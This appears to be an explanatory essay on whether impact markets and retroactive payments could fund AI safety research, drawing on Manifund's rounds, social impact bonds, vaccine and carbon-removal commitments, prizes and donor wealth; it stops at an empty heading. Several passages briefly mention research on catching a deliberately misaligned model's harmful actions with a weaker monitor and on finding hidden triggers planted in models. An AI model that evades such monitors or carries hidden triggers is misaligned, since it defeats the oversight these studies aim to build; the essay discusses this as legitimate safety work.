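Manifund noted that many of the obviously good proposals were no longer available to investors because Alexander had already made his ordinary grants. The remaining proposals covered so many subjects that investors struggled to compare them.

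AI safety was a small part of the round. In Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander wrote that he was reluctant to fund it himself because he found it hard to judge and might have conflicts of interest. He therefore expected more of these proposals to reach the market, although the organisers would remove any that might do severe harm. According to *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, the projects that raised their minimum included the first year of the group AI Safety Tokyo. Investors also funded a public online Turing test, in which people try to tell an AI from a human. Chen thought the test was relevant to research on AI deception.

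Despite his reluctance, Alexander gave two AI alignment projects ordinary grants of $40,000 and $59,000, which he announced on Astral Codex Ten. Together, the grants were about twice what the market raised for all its projects.

### What happened to the 2024 certificates

Manifund planned to send the possible buyers reports on the projects at the end of 2024 so they could make offers. When Alexander was preparing his next grants round, he still hadn't decided how to value the certificates. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* explains that he had promised to judge them by the same standards as new proposals, but later realised that this rule was too vague, because only finished projects have a track record.

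He considered asking experts what the results were worth. He also considered showing them a finished project as if it were a new proposal and asking how much funding they would recommend, but couldn't think of a practical way to do this. Investors had therefore bought certificates before the main buyer knew how he would value them. Even if they had correctly predicted which projects would succeed, they couldn't have known how much a success would earn.

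The certificates also faced a lot of competition for money. Alexander had promised to consider them on equal terms with new applications. His next round funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Play-money traders had little idea which certificates would earn a profit. In the prediction market *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, they gave one project a 75% chance but left most of the others at 50%.

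Manifund's 2026 retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?*, doesn't give a total for what buyers paid after the 2024 round. In the discussion below it, Manifund mentioned a small example of retroactive funding but said it had never done any on a really large scale. The round is therefore evidence of how much investors were willing to put in, but not of what they earned.

### Why Manifund moved away from small tests

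In *What happened to impact markets?*, Chen argues that small impact markets aren't worth the complication. They need people who can study an unusual project and judge what it might become, as early investors in start-ups do, and few people have both the skill and the time. They also need founders, investors, judges and buyers to coordinate, and each group has to learn how the system works.

The earlier rounds support this explanation. A project that raises $1,000 may need almost as many documents, explanations and evaluations as one that raises $100,000. An investor can't justify spending weeks researching a $500 investment, and a judge may spend more time on a project than the payment is worth. Christiano and Grace had the same problem in their first $1,000 round.

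Long waits made it hard for Manifund to learn from its tests. After investors funded the 2023 projects, the organisers had little to do for six months, and in that time they took up regranting, in which a donor gives experts a budget and lets them choose the grants. By 2024 Manifund was planning to give about $1.6 million to six experts for AI safety projects, more than 30 times what the 2024 market had raised. Regranting lets experts use their knowledge without financing projects themselves or predicting what a later buyer will pay.

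In its 2024 review, Manifund said it still hadn't found a case where certificates had improved funding decisions. Without better decisions, funding projects through a market is rarely as cheap as giving grants. But none of the rounds compared investors' choices with a grantmaker's choices from the same list of projects, so they couldn't measure whether investors chose better.

Chen still thinks impact markets are the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, and that AI systems may have made unusual projects cheaper to value. Others in the field seem less interested. When he proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a 2026 conference, nobody signed up, even though the speakers included Christiano and Alexander. Manifund now plans to start with play-money demonstrations and to publish its estimates of what different charities or funds achieve.

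### Evidence about profit-seeking investors

Together, the 2023 forecasting round and the 2024 grants round raised about $83,000. Without the $7,400 from a founder's family and the $17,000 from Makiievskyi, the total was about $59,000. That is less than the $100,000 needed for the single safety study in the running example.

Only the 2023 investors could keep their winnings as cash, and even they may not have been trying to make money. Alexander had warned them that he would spend no more than $40,000, yet the prices they paid implied that the projects were worth $45,000 in total. A purely profit-seeking investor would have noticed that the whole group was likely to lose. Some investors probably wanted to support the projects or take part in an experiment, so their investments are weak evidence of what venture funds or pension funds would do.

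Tax gave people another reason not to invest in the 2023 round for profit. One reader of Astral Codex Ten paid tax at about 50% and could deduct ordinary donations, so a charity would get about $200 from a gift that cost him $100 after tax. He didn't expect certificates to earn as much as ordinary investments either, so he saw little reason to buy them for profit or for charity.

The low interest is still a warning, because the organisers advertised to readers who were unusually likely to understand the idea, many of whom had money and an interest in forecasting or AI. If few of them wanted to study small charitable projects, a professional investor with no connection to the field would probably need a much larger reward to do so.

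However, the trials don't show how investors would respond to such a reward, because none of them offered a large, guaranteed sum in cash. In the 2023 round, one buyer had a small budget and decided everything after six months, and Alexander himself called the market "in many ways fake". In 2024, the buyers had far more money but made no binding promise to spend it on certificates, and investors couldn't keep the profits.

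The trials were also too small to show whether investors can choose successful projects more often than a grantmaker. Suppose a grantmaker's projects succeed 10% of the time and investors' projects succeed 20% of the time, which is about the advantage a market would need to match the cost of grants, according to the safety study. In a round of 18 projects, investors with a 20% success rate would have three or more successes 73% of the time. But investors who were no better than the grantmaker would also have three or more 27% of the time, so three successes would not be strong evidence of skill.

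A round of 100 projects would be more conclusive. Investors with a 20% success rate would have at least 15 successes about 92% of the time, compared with 7% for investors no better than the grantmaker. If each project cost $100,000, investors would have to put in $10 million, about 120 times what the 2023 and 2024 rounds raised together.

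## What older schemes that pay for results show about private investors

In other fields, governments, foundations and companies have made the large, binding offers that the impact-market trials lacked, promising to pay for results such as fewer crimes, more vaccinations and less carbon dioxide in the air. Private investors have often put in money, but usually with help from charities or for work already close to success.

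### Social impact bonds

In a social impact bond, investors pay for a social programme upfront, and a government or donor repays them, usually with a return, if the programme meets measured targets. *The Impact Bond Dataset* (Carter, Outes Velarde and colleagues, 2024) notes that this isn't a conventional bond, because repayment depends on results. Unlike the buyer of an impact certificate, the government or donor signs a contract and sets the price before the work begins.

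Impact bonds have spread widely without raising much money. The Government Outcomes Lab's *INDIGO milestone 300 impact bonds and counting* (2024) reports that the worldwide total reached 300 in November 2024. The same Oxford research group's *May 2024 impact bond landscape* (2024) counted 292 bonds. The 234 with investment data had raised more than $764 million, with a median of about $1.2 million. In 2016 there were 60 bonds, which had raised $216 million (ThinkAdvisor's *Social Impact Bonds Gain Global Momentum*). The amount raised has therefore grown by roughly $70 million a year, less than half of what the interpretability company Goodfire raised in a single round.

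The first social impact bond began in 2010 and funded services to prevent reoffending by men released from Peterborough prison in England. Seventeen investors, mostly charitable trusts and foundations, put up £5 million for mentoring and help with housing, work and addiction. The men had served sentences of less than a year, and at the time the probation service did not have to support them after release.

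The Ministry of Justice and the Big Lottery Fund agreed to pay if reconvictions in the year after release fell by 10% in any one group of about 1,000 men, or by 7.5% across all the groups. Evaluators compared the men with similar prisoners released from other prisons. Reconvictions were 8.4% lower in the first group, too little to trigger an early payment, but 9% lower across the first two groups. In 2017 the investors got their money back plus a return of just over 3% a year. The government had planned a third group but dropped the plan when it reorganised probation services across the country.

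In 2012 the bank Goldman Sachs invested in a bond at New York's Rikers Island jail, agreeing to lend up to $9.6 million for group therapy for 16- to 18-year-olds held there. The city would repay the loan in full if reoffending fell by 10%, and would add up to $2.1 million for larger reductions. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, compared the participants with similar teenagers from earlier years and found no effect. The programme ended in 2015, and the city did not have to repay anything.

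Goldman Sachs had lent $7.2 million by then but lost only $1.2 million. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of Michael Bloomberg, who was the city's mayor when the deal began, had guaranteed most of the loan and covered the other $6 million, so the charity lost five times as much as the bank. If the bank had lent the full $9.6 million, it could have lost at most $2.4 million.

These two bonds are weak evidence that a promise of payment attracts profit-seeking investors. Foundations accepted a 3% return at Peterborough, and some of them might otherwise have given the money away. Goldman Sachs took a risk that a grantmaker would normally bear, but only after a charity had taken on most of it.

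### Who the investors were, and what the contracts cost

The UK government's Life Chances Fund supported 29 bonds in England between 2016 and 2025, on problems such as homelessness and youth unemployment. Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi (2026) report in *Transforming Public Services* that investors supplied £27.4 million, while central government and local public bodies paid £125.8 million for results. The investors were "socially motivated", meaning they wanted social benefits as well as a financial return. The fund required each project to have such an investor, so the investors' presence doesn't show that the projects needed them.

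NORRAG's *Education Impact Bonds* gives totals for 140 education bonds, with $184 million of upfront capital and up to $445 million in payments for results. The investors did not keep the difference. In a programme that helps people continuously, payments for the first participants can finance services for later ones, so investors only have to cover the costs that those payments don't. A safety study that earns one payment at the end can't finance itself this way, so its investors would have to supply the whole budget.

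In the evaluation, local public bodies and service providers ranked eight accomplishments of the bonds. Both groups put transferring risk and introducing market discipline, two of the main reasons for involving private investors, at the bottom. They ranked expanding successful programmes and obtaining additional funding higher. The evaluation did not examine the investors' role directly.

Some of the programmes improved services. In Kirklees, in the north of England, nearly all the same organisations provided housing support before and after the council adopted a bond. People who received support under the bond were 5 percentage points more likely to be in work a year later than similar people under the old contracts. The cost per person fell from £4,856 to £3,236. But the bond also came with a new coordinating organisation, a more personal style of support and a £250,000 fund for participants'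 individual needs. The evaluation can't separate the effect of private investment from that of these changes.

Setting up the bonds took a lot of work. The Life Chances Fund received 197 expressions of interest, of which 29 became projects. It spent £3.7 million on grants to help applicants get specialist advice, equal to about 14% of the money investors later supplied. The first project started 21 months after the fund opened.

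Running costs were harder to measure. In five projects that helped people with health conditions or disabilities find work, the transaction costs that evaluators could price were about 6% lower than expected, mainly because investment cost less than forecast. Management cost more than forecast, partly because providers had to collect detailed evidence that people had stayed in their jobs.

Frontline staff in the employment projects were often unaware of the payments and said they wanted to help their clients. The payments had more influence on Social Finance, the organisation that managed the contracts, which set achievable targets and coached the providers. When a project reached its payment limit, managers gave more attention to projects that could still earn money. In an impact market, investors might likewise help safety researchers with money and advice, but they would have little reason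 to continue once further results no longer raised the payment.

Reports of success should also be read with some caution. ThinkAdvisor's figures came from Social Finance, which develops these bonds. The figures showed positive outcomes for 21 of the 22 bonds with results by 2016, although only four had fully repaid investors with a return. Carter and colleagues warn that comparisons could be biased because organisations share data voluntarily and results and prices are often missing.

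The UK government is nevertheless expanding the approach. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Better Futures Fund* describes a £500 million programme for children and families in England. Its first round opened in September 2026 with £37 million, and most of the rest will follow from summer 2027. Projects can claim payments until March 2036. The fund gives investors a large public buyer for years, but public money still pays for the results.

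### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The largest early test of a binding promise to buy a future product was for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which can cause pneumonia and meningitis and was killing up to a million young children a year. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a vaccine suitable for poor countries. The Center for Global Development reports that the World Bank held the donors' money in trust, so companies did not have to rely on each donor's goodwill.

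Under the commitment, a company agreed to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, would pay this price with some help from those countries, and the donors' fund would add another $3.50 for each early dose. A company could claim a share of the fund in proportion to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year.

For example, a company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, could claim up to $225 million. That would pay for an extra $3.50 a dose on about the first 64 million of its 300 million doses. The extra money would help the company recover the cost of building factories without committing Gavi to the higher price for the full ten years.

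By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to CGD. That estimate includes lives the vaccines would have saved without the commitment. Gavi also spent $3.3 billion of its own money on the programme, in addition to the subsidy.

People disagree about what the commitment caused. Stan writes in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* that it brought forward the development and distribution of the vaccines by around five years. Chris Snyder, an economist who helped design the commitment, says in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that the research would probably have happened anyway, because companies could sell a better vaccine in rich countries. An earlier version had sold there for $180 per three-dose course, and two companies already had new vaccines in late-stage trials.

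Snyder finds better evidence that the programme sped up distribution. He and his colleagues compared it with the introduction of a rotavirus vaccine, on which Gavi spent a similar amount without this kind of commitment. The pneumococcal vaccine spread about five years faster, though Snyder acknowledges that they compared only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways. His account of the research is more convincing than Stan's because the companies were already running trials. The commitment probably brought private money into factories, but little evidence suggests that it paid for a discovery.

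The designers chose this disease partly because a vaccine was close to ready. They had first considered malaria, which killed more people but was much harder to prevent. Snyder explains that even if a promise attracted ten times as much investment and raised the chance of a malaria vaccine from 10% to 20%, there would still be no vaccine 80% of the time. Donors might then conclude that the promise had failed. Exploratory safety research has the same difficulty, because a funder could double the number of successes and still see mostly failures.

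### Frontier's carbon-removal purchases

Frontier, a company owned by the payments firm Stripe, applies the idea of paying for results to removing carbon dioxide from the air. It began in 2022 with $925 million from several large companies. *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced a further commitment in June from buyers including Google, Shopify and Anthropic, bringing the total to $1.8 billion.

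Frontier pays some early-stage companies in advance for small amounts of carbon removal, which is closer to push funding. Its larger contracts set a price per ton and pay only on delivery. The October 2026 figures in Frontier's *Progress* show $679 million of contracts for about 1.84 million tons, an average of $370 a ton. Companies had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5% of the contracted tons. Because the larger contracts pay only on delivery, somebody else has to finance most of the equipment, as a seed investor would in an impact market.

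Some evidence suggests the contracts help companies raise that money. Frontier's *Annual update 2024* (2025) reports that its suppliers raised more than $400 million from investors in 2024. In an anonymous survey, 97% of founders said Frontier had sped up their company's progress. Among the newest group of companies with advance purchases, 67% said Frontier's launch had played a role in their decision to start a company. These answers are better evidence of an effect than the $400 million, since Frontier picks promising companies that might have attracted investors anyway. But the founders may have overstated the influence of an important customer, and Frontier says it is too early to be sure.

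The promise did not protect the industry from a wider fall in investment. Verdantix's *Carbon removal industry needs growth capital to scale* reports that investment peaked at $1.5 billion in 2022 and dropped to $856 million in 2023. It attributes the drop to weak corporate demand, the difficulty of selling stakes in carbon removal companies, and trouble in venture capital generally. Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) also notes declining venture funding, and says Frontier's biggest worry is whether demand will keep up as companies grow. Investment might have fallen further without Frontier, but there is no comparison group to show by how much.

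Microsoft's purchases show how much investors depend on a buyer that hasn't signed a contract. The company accounted for about 90% of the carbon-removal market in 2025, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*. In April 2026 its staff told some developers that Microsoft was pausing purchases (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused*). Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reports that employees told at least three developers the company was shelving contracts still under negotiation. Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

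Frontier's new contracts will run for eight to ten years, with some lasting until 2040, so that companies can finance commercial plants. A long contract can reassure a lender because the buyer pays on each delivery. A safety study usually produces one result to sell, so a long contract would only delay its single payment.

### What prizes can change without investors

Prizes have a much longer record. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studied awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. It compared the prizes with the number of competition entries and with patents in the same fields.

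Prizes attracted more entries and seem to have improved the quality of patents. A society might have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. To account for this, the researchers also looked at years when the society rotated its prizes between types of machine on a fixed schedule, and the effect on patents was especially clear in those years.

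Medals had more influence than cash. A medal could help an inventor sell ploughs or steam engines to farmers, so the prize added to the rewards of an existing market. A safety researcher could also use a medal to build a reputation or find a better job, but a seed investor who owned a share of the project would gain much less from it. The study is good evidence that rewards can direct inventors' effort, but it doesn't show that outside investors will finance that effort.

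### The conditions that brought investors in

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who has to pay | When payment arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peterborough** | Fewer reconvictions than in a comparison group | The government and the Big Lottery Fund, under contract | After about seven years |
| **Rikers Island** | Less reoffending than in a comparison group | New York City, under contract | Within a planned four years |
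| **Pneumococcal vaccine** | Each dose supplied | Gavi and donors, with the donors' money in trust | As doses arrive |
| **Frontier's larger contracts** | Each ton of carbon dioxide removed | Member companies, under contract | As companies remove the carbon |
| **The safety study in an impact market** | A judgement that the result is valuable | A foundation, with no obligation unless it makes a binding promise | After two years, in one payment |

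Investors in these schemes had a target they could measure and a buyer who had the money and was contractually bound to pay. Commercial investors could usually expect at least some payment within a few years. The Peterborough investors waited longer for a low return, but most of them were charities. Investors accept a smaller payment when it is more certain and comes sooner, but these conditions don't always attract them. The Rikers Island scheme also needed a guarantee.

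A safety funder could meet two of the conditions by putting money in trust and paying soon after a study ends. Finding a target to pay for is harder. Under a vaccine commitment, a funder can pay for doses because trials have already shown that the vaccine prevents disease. A safety funder could pay each time a laboratory adopts a new method, but nobody has run an equivalent trial to show that the method prevents a catastrophe.

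### Measuring a catastrophe that did not happen

Evaluators at Peterborough could compare about 1,000 men who received support with thousands who didn't. A global catastrophe would affect everybody at once, so evaluators of safety research would have no comparison group to show what would have happened without the research. The most likely outcome may also be the same whether or not the research worked.

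Suppose a funder thinks a safety method has a 50% chance of lowering the risk of a catastrophe over the next ten years from 10% to 5%, and a 50% chance of doing nothing. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the funder should raise its estimate that the method works from 50% to only 51.4%, because a safe decade was likely either way. If the catastrophe does happen, the funder may no longer exist, and the catastrophe could have happened even if the method worked.

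A promise to pay $2 million after ten safe years would therefore reward useful and useless methods almost equally, paying an average of $1.9 million for the useful method and $1.8 million for the useless one. Only the extra $100,000 would reward the investor for choosing the better method, and it would have to compensate for the ten-year wait and any extra cost of the research.

Carbon removal may be a useful precedent, because its buyers also lacked established measurements at first. Frontier says that permanent carbon removal had no independent registries or standards in 2022, but that registries have since verified deliveries from all the main methods. Some methods still depend partly on models. Companies that add alkaline material to the sea, for example, need ocean models to estimate how much carbon dioxide it removes, though scientists can check parts of those models against measurements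 of the water. Scientists can't check estimates of how much a safety method lowers the risk of human extinction in this way, because there are no past human extinctions to compare them with.

Safety funders would have to pay for something they can observe earlier. They could train hidden faults into models and pay for methods that find them, or reward a fall in minor accidents involving AI agents. Investors would understand these targets, but a method that finds planted faults may miss those that arise naturally, and minor accidents could become rarer while the risk of a disaster grows. The Kirklees scheme had a milder form of this problem, as some staff felt the set outcomes conflicted with what their clients most wanted.

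A clear test also shifts risk from investors to the funder. If the contract pays for finding 90 of 100 planted faults, investors can collect even if the method fails on real faults. If half the methods that pass would fail in practice, the funder pays twice as much for each one that works. The funder could withhold some of the money until researchers had tried the method on newer models, but investors would then wait longer and be less certain of being paid.

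## Whether retroactive payment would move capital to safety research now

The vaccine and carbon-removal schemes attracted investors because buyers with enough money had signed contracts to pay for results they could measure. As of late 2026, AI safety has wealthy donors and may soon have many more. If these donors can afford to pay for good research directly, investors would have to contribute something other than capital.

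### The money available to donors

Eleven of the main AI safety funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals rely partly on guesses from public information, and they count some money twice because funders sometimes give to each other.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
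| **Longview Philanthropy** | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| **Macroscopic** | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| **Seven smaller funders** | About $60 million | About $90 million | 16 |

Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, and Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its safety programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, so the total includes some work that others would not call AI safety.

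Much larger sums may follow. In May, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders had also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), Ransohoff estimates all this new philanthropic wealth at roughly $370 billion, enough for $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year.

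Anthropic has since gone public at $83 a share. The sale raised $93.5 billion, but nearly all of it went to the company, according to Anthropic (2026). The money for charity will come from other shares. Canelakes (2026) calculates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that a new company fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts were together worth roughly $136 billion at the sale price. The founders' pledges would add $112 billion.

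OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 (Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Investors had offered to buy shares privately at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). At the lower valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $312 billion. Adding Anthropic's $248 billion brings the total to $560 billion on paper.

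Safety research may receive only a small part of this. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. It suggests that the company's new fund might instead donate large sums to traditional non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly.

Donors may also give slowly. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich points out that wealthy people have tended to give away 1% to 1.5% a year, far less than the roughly 10% behind Ransohoff's estimate. On $560 billion, giving for all causes would be at most about $8 billion a year at the usual rate, compared with $56 billion at 10%. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thinks 10% is possible but very uncertain.

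Chuzeville modelled how much money might reach safety research from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. Chuzeville defines the field more narrowly than the table does, and estimates its 2025 funding at $220 million. In the main scenario, annual funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays level. In 2028, the field can use only $920 million of that effectively. By the end of 2032, a total of about $20 billion has gone unused, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033.

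Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. The eleven funders already expected to give nearly twice $920 million in 2026. Their broader definition of safety explains some of the difference, but the model may also underestimate how fast the field can grow. Even so, money could soon stop being the main limit on safety research.

### The shortage of people who can choose

Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grantmaking. The eleven funders have about 110 full-time staff on AI safety, including support staff, so each staff member would handle an average of about $16 million in 2026. At the OpenAI Foundation, the average would be $125 million. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, says in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that "deploying philanthropic capital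 is hard".

Ransohoff wants many more people to choose projects and carry them out. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace*, a reply to her essay, agrees but rejects her view that the main question is whether donors can find $50 billion worth of compelling projects.

Choosing good projects to fund takes a lot of work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant round in which the British government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed them all, shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. The programme has £27 million in total.

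The rejections don't show how much good research goes unfunded, because many of the proposals may have been weak. But 41 teams passed the first screening and still got no grant. An investor who could predict which of them would succeed would be useful even to a very rich foundation.

Plentiful money also weakens the objection that impact markets cost more per success than grants. In the running example, a success costs the foundation $1.95 million through the market and $1 million through grants. A foundation that has run out of projects it can assess might reasonably pay the higher price for an extra success. But it could also save the money until the field has grown, or give it to another cause now.

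A foundation could get better judgement more cheaply by hiring more grantmakers. If a grantmaker costs $400,000 a year, including support, and handles $16 million of grants, that adds 2.5% to the cost of the grants. Halving each grantmaker's workload would raise this to 5%, still far below the 95% that the market adds in the running example. Investors are therefore worth the extra cost only if they know things that a foundation can't learn by hiring people or by giving outside experts a budget to distribute.

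Some useful judgement wouldn't earn an investor anything. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* praises an essay about "field strategists", who look for important problems that nobody is working on and may leave others to solve them. A strategist who published a plan for others to carry out would own no share in the resulting projects.

### Work that still lacks money

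The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals. It has been looking for new leadership and warns of delays, and it is expected to give about half its usual $6 million this year. Investors are unlikely to fill this gap by funding new researchers' small projects one at a time, because of fixed legal and administrative costs. If one certificate covered twenty $10,000 studies, $10,000 of such costs would add only 5%, but somebody would still have to choose the studies.

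Investors could add most by funding teams outside the main networks. Critics say that AI safety funders rely heavily on contacts in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that some take more than four months to decide. An investor in Nairobi or São Paulo might know good researchers whom these funders have never met, but would have to predict what a distant foundation will value two years later.

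Investigations of AI companies need independent donors more than seed investors, because much of the new philanthropic money will come from people and institutions that own shares in these companies. Researchers may not want to take that money, and investors may doubt that such donors would pay for findings that lower the value of their own shares.

Some safety work can't wait for donors to sell their shares. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Investors could advance the money, but setting up a market may take longer than the employees' wait. The founders' wait is longer, but their pledges are not legally binding, so investors would need a firmer promise. Berger proposes that donors who already have cash spend it faster.

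### Prizes, purchase commitments and companies

*AI safety prizes*, by Oscar Delaney (OscarD, 2026), argues that donors should pay for some safety work after it succeeds. One drawback is that prizes give competing teams less reason to share early results, so several may waste time on the same dead end. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for teams that publish partial results or promising failures.

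OscarD would combine the prize with a grant for researchers who can't afford to wait for it, instead of relying only on investors. In the running example, the foundation could give each study $50,000 and investors could supply the other half. The prize for a success would then have to be $980,000, and the foundation would spend about $1.48 million per success, including the grants. That is midway between the cost of grants alone and the cost of a full impact market, and investors would still risk their own money when choosing teams.

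In a reply, Austin Chen of Manifund wrote that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, making it easy to take part and giving quick feedback. He thinks the size of the prize matters less. In his view, Astral Codex Ten's book review contests were very good at finding talented writers, while some Open Philanthropy contests with much larger prizes were less successful. He would like to see a "Nobel prize" for AI safety that people want mainly for its prestige. Such a prize could motivate researchers, but its prestige wouldn't repay the investors who funded their work.

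Supporters of larger pull funds want donors to commit billions of dollars. They would first spend a few million deciding which results to reward, and ask experts to price each one. One suggested price is $1.2 billion for a precisely defined way to automate the tracing of a model's internal reasoning. Investors could then buy shares in the teams competing for the money.

Prizes have attracted much more spending than they paid out. Twenty-six teams spent over $100 million trying to win the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE. But an investor who owned a share of every team would have lost about 90%, counting only the prize money. The winning technology also had commercial value, and Richard Branson licensed it to start Virgin Galactic. Investors in a safety method with no customers could be repaid only from the prize.

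Investors would also worry about the judges. In one later XPRIZE contest, the organisers added rules partway through and many competitors dropped out. Several finalists met the published criteria but failed a subjective assessment. Nobody won the grand prize, so putting the money in trust wouldn't have protected the finalists' backers.

Another proposal is a purchase commitment for safety tools. Donors would add to the price that AI laboratories pay for a tool that meets a set standard, as donors did for early doses under the vaccine commitment. Suppose a tool for monitoring models costs $20 million to build, and each of ten laboratories would pay $1 million for it. If donors added $2 million to each sale, the supplier would receive $30 million instead of $10 million.

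This arrangement protects donors from paying for a tool that no laboratory wants. It also limits what donors can support, because laboratories won't pay for something that mainly benefits outsiders. Donors could cover almost the whole price, but then a sale would no longer be good evidence that the tool is useful. If only three laboratories bought it, the supplier would get $9 million, less than half its costs. With so few possible customers, investors would probably want some orders in advance.

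Manifund's plan to replace certificates with company shares relies on charitable money both to buy the first shares and to reward success later. *What happened to impact markets?* gives the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which raises money from donors, as an example of an early funder, and Coefficient Giving as an example of a later buyer. Profit-seeking investors could join in, but the plan doesn't depend on them. Many existing groups, including METR, are non-profits, so they have no shares to sell.

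### Which results a funder could specify

OscarD considers how easily a prize could define success in several kinds of safety work. The table adds how likely private investors would be to finance each kind.

| Result | How a funder could define it | Would investors finance it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware that limits or checks the use of AI chips** | Detailed technical requirements | Probably, with a purchase contract |
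| **A system that catches a misaligned model's harmful actions** | A pass mark on a fixed test | Possibly, if payment comes quickly |
| **Discovery of a trigger hidden in a model** | An exact answer, if the funder planted the trigger | Probably only in small amounts |
| **A major advance in alignment** | The opinion of an expert panel | Only if they trust the panel |
| **A good AI policy** | Opinions that are likely to differ | Probably not |

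Hardware is the most promising category. For example, the AI Futures Project has argued for modifying data centres so that they can run existing AI models but not train new ones. A donor could promise to buy a set number of the necessary devices, or offer a prize for a prototype that meets limits on cost and quality. Investors understand hardware companies with signed orders. The donor risks paying for devices that work but that no government or company agrees to install.

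For the second category, a team might use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that researchers have deliberately misaligned. To win, the team would have to flag enough of the stronger model's harmful actions without using too much computing power. The test is clear, but it has the same weakness as any test that uses planted faults.

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already run a $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger in a model. OscarD likes this kind of problem but warns that interpretability research changes direction quickly, so a prize for a particular method could be irrelevant within a year. For example, interest has declined in sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's activations into recognisable concepts.

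A donor could offer billions of dollars to whoever solves alignment and pay once a diverse panel of researchers agrees that it has been solved. OscarD thinks progress will probably come in many small steps, so a single prize at the end would not be the best approach. It would be even worse for investors, who might wait many years and then find that the winner had built on the work of the team they funded without owing them anything.

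The results that are easiest to specify are mostly engineering and security products, which private investors already fund when customers will pay. Exploratory alignment research needs the money more, but its investors would have to bet on someone's opinion of the results. When a result has a clear test, an AI system can also try many solutions and score them without human help. As this gets cheaper, a foundation could buy the computing time itself and would have less need for investors' money to pay a research team.

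### Who gains from waiting

OscarD argues that donors with fast-growing investments could easily more than double the value of their money by paying later. In the running example, a foundation has to pay $1.95 million for a success after two years. If its investments grow by 5% a year, it needs $1.77 million today. If they grow by 40% a year, it needs $1 million, which is what a success costs through grants.

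However, anybody with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's shares, and an investor who expects AI shares to grow by 40% a year won't accept 25% on a risky certificate. If investors in the study wanted 40% too, the payment would have to rise to $2.45 million, which would again cost the foundation $1.25 million today. The foundation gains from waiting only if its own investments grow faster than the return investors demand. That could happen if it owns shares they cannot buy, or if it is more optimistic than they are and turns out to be right.

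The foundation's investments could also shrink. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of almost 10%. A foundation that keeps its money in such shares might be unable to pay when certificates come due. It could reassure investors by selling the shares and putting the cash in trust, but it would then give up the growth it was waiting for.

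Waiting for a retroactive payment is riskier for investors if AI may soon change the world. If they see, for example, a 10% chance each year that a catastrophe or another upheaval will make the payment worthless, a successful project must earn more to justify the investment.

| Wait | Payment needed with no such risk | Payment needed with a 10% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Two years** | $1.95 million | $2.41 million |
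| **Five years** | $3.81 million | $6.46 million |

Investors might also care less about a large payment if advanced AI brings material abundance rather than disaster. Reich notes that if such abundance arrives within ten or twenty years, philanthropy may have fewer needs to meet, which is a reason to give sooner.

Manifund suggests, perhaps jokingly, that the final buyer of good results will probably be God or a future superintelligence that shares human values. A profit-seeking investor can't value a promise from either. If safety research is urgent, a foundation that can pay for it now should not wait for investors who want to be sure of a later payment.

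### AI systems as judges

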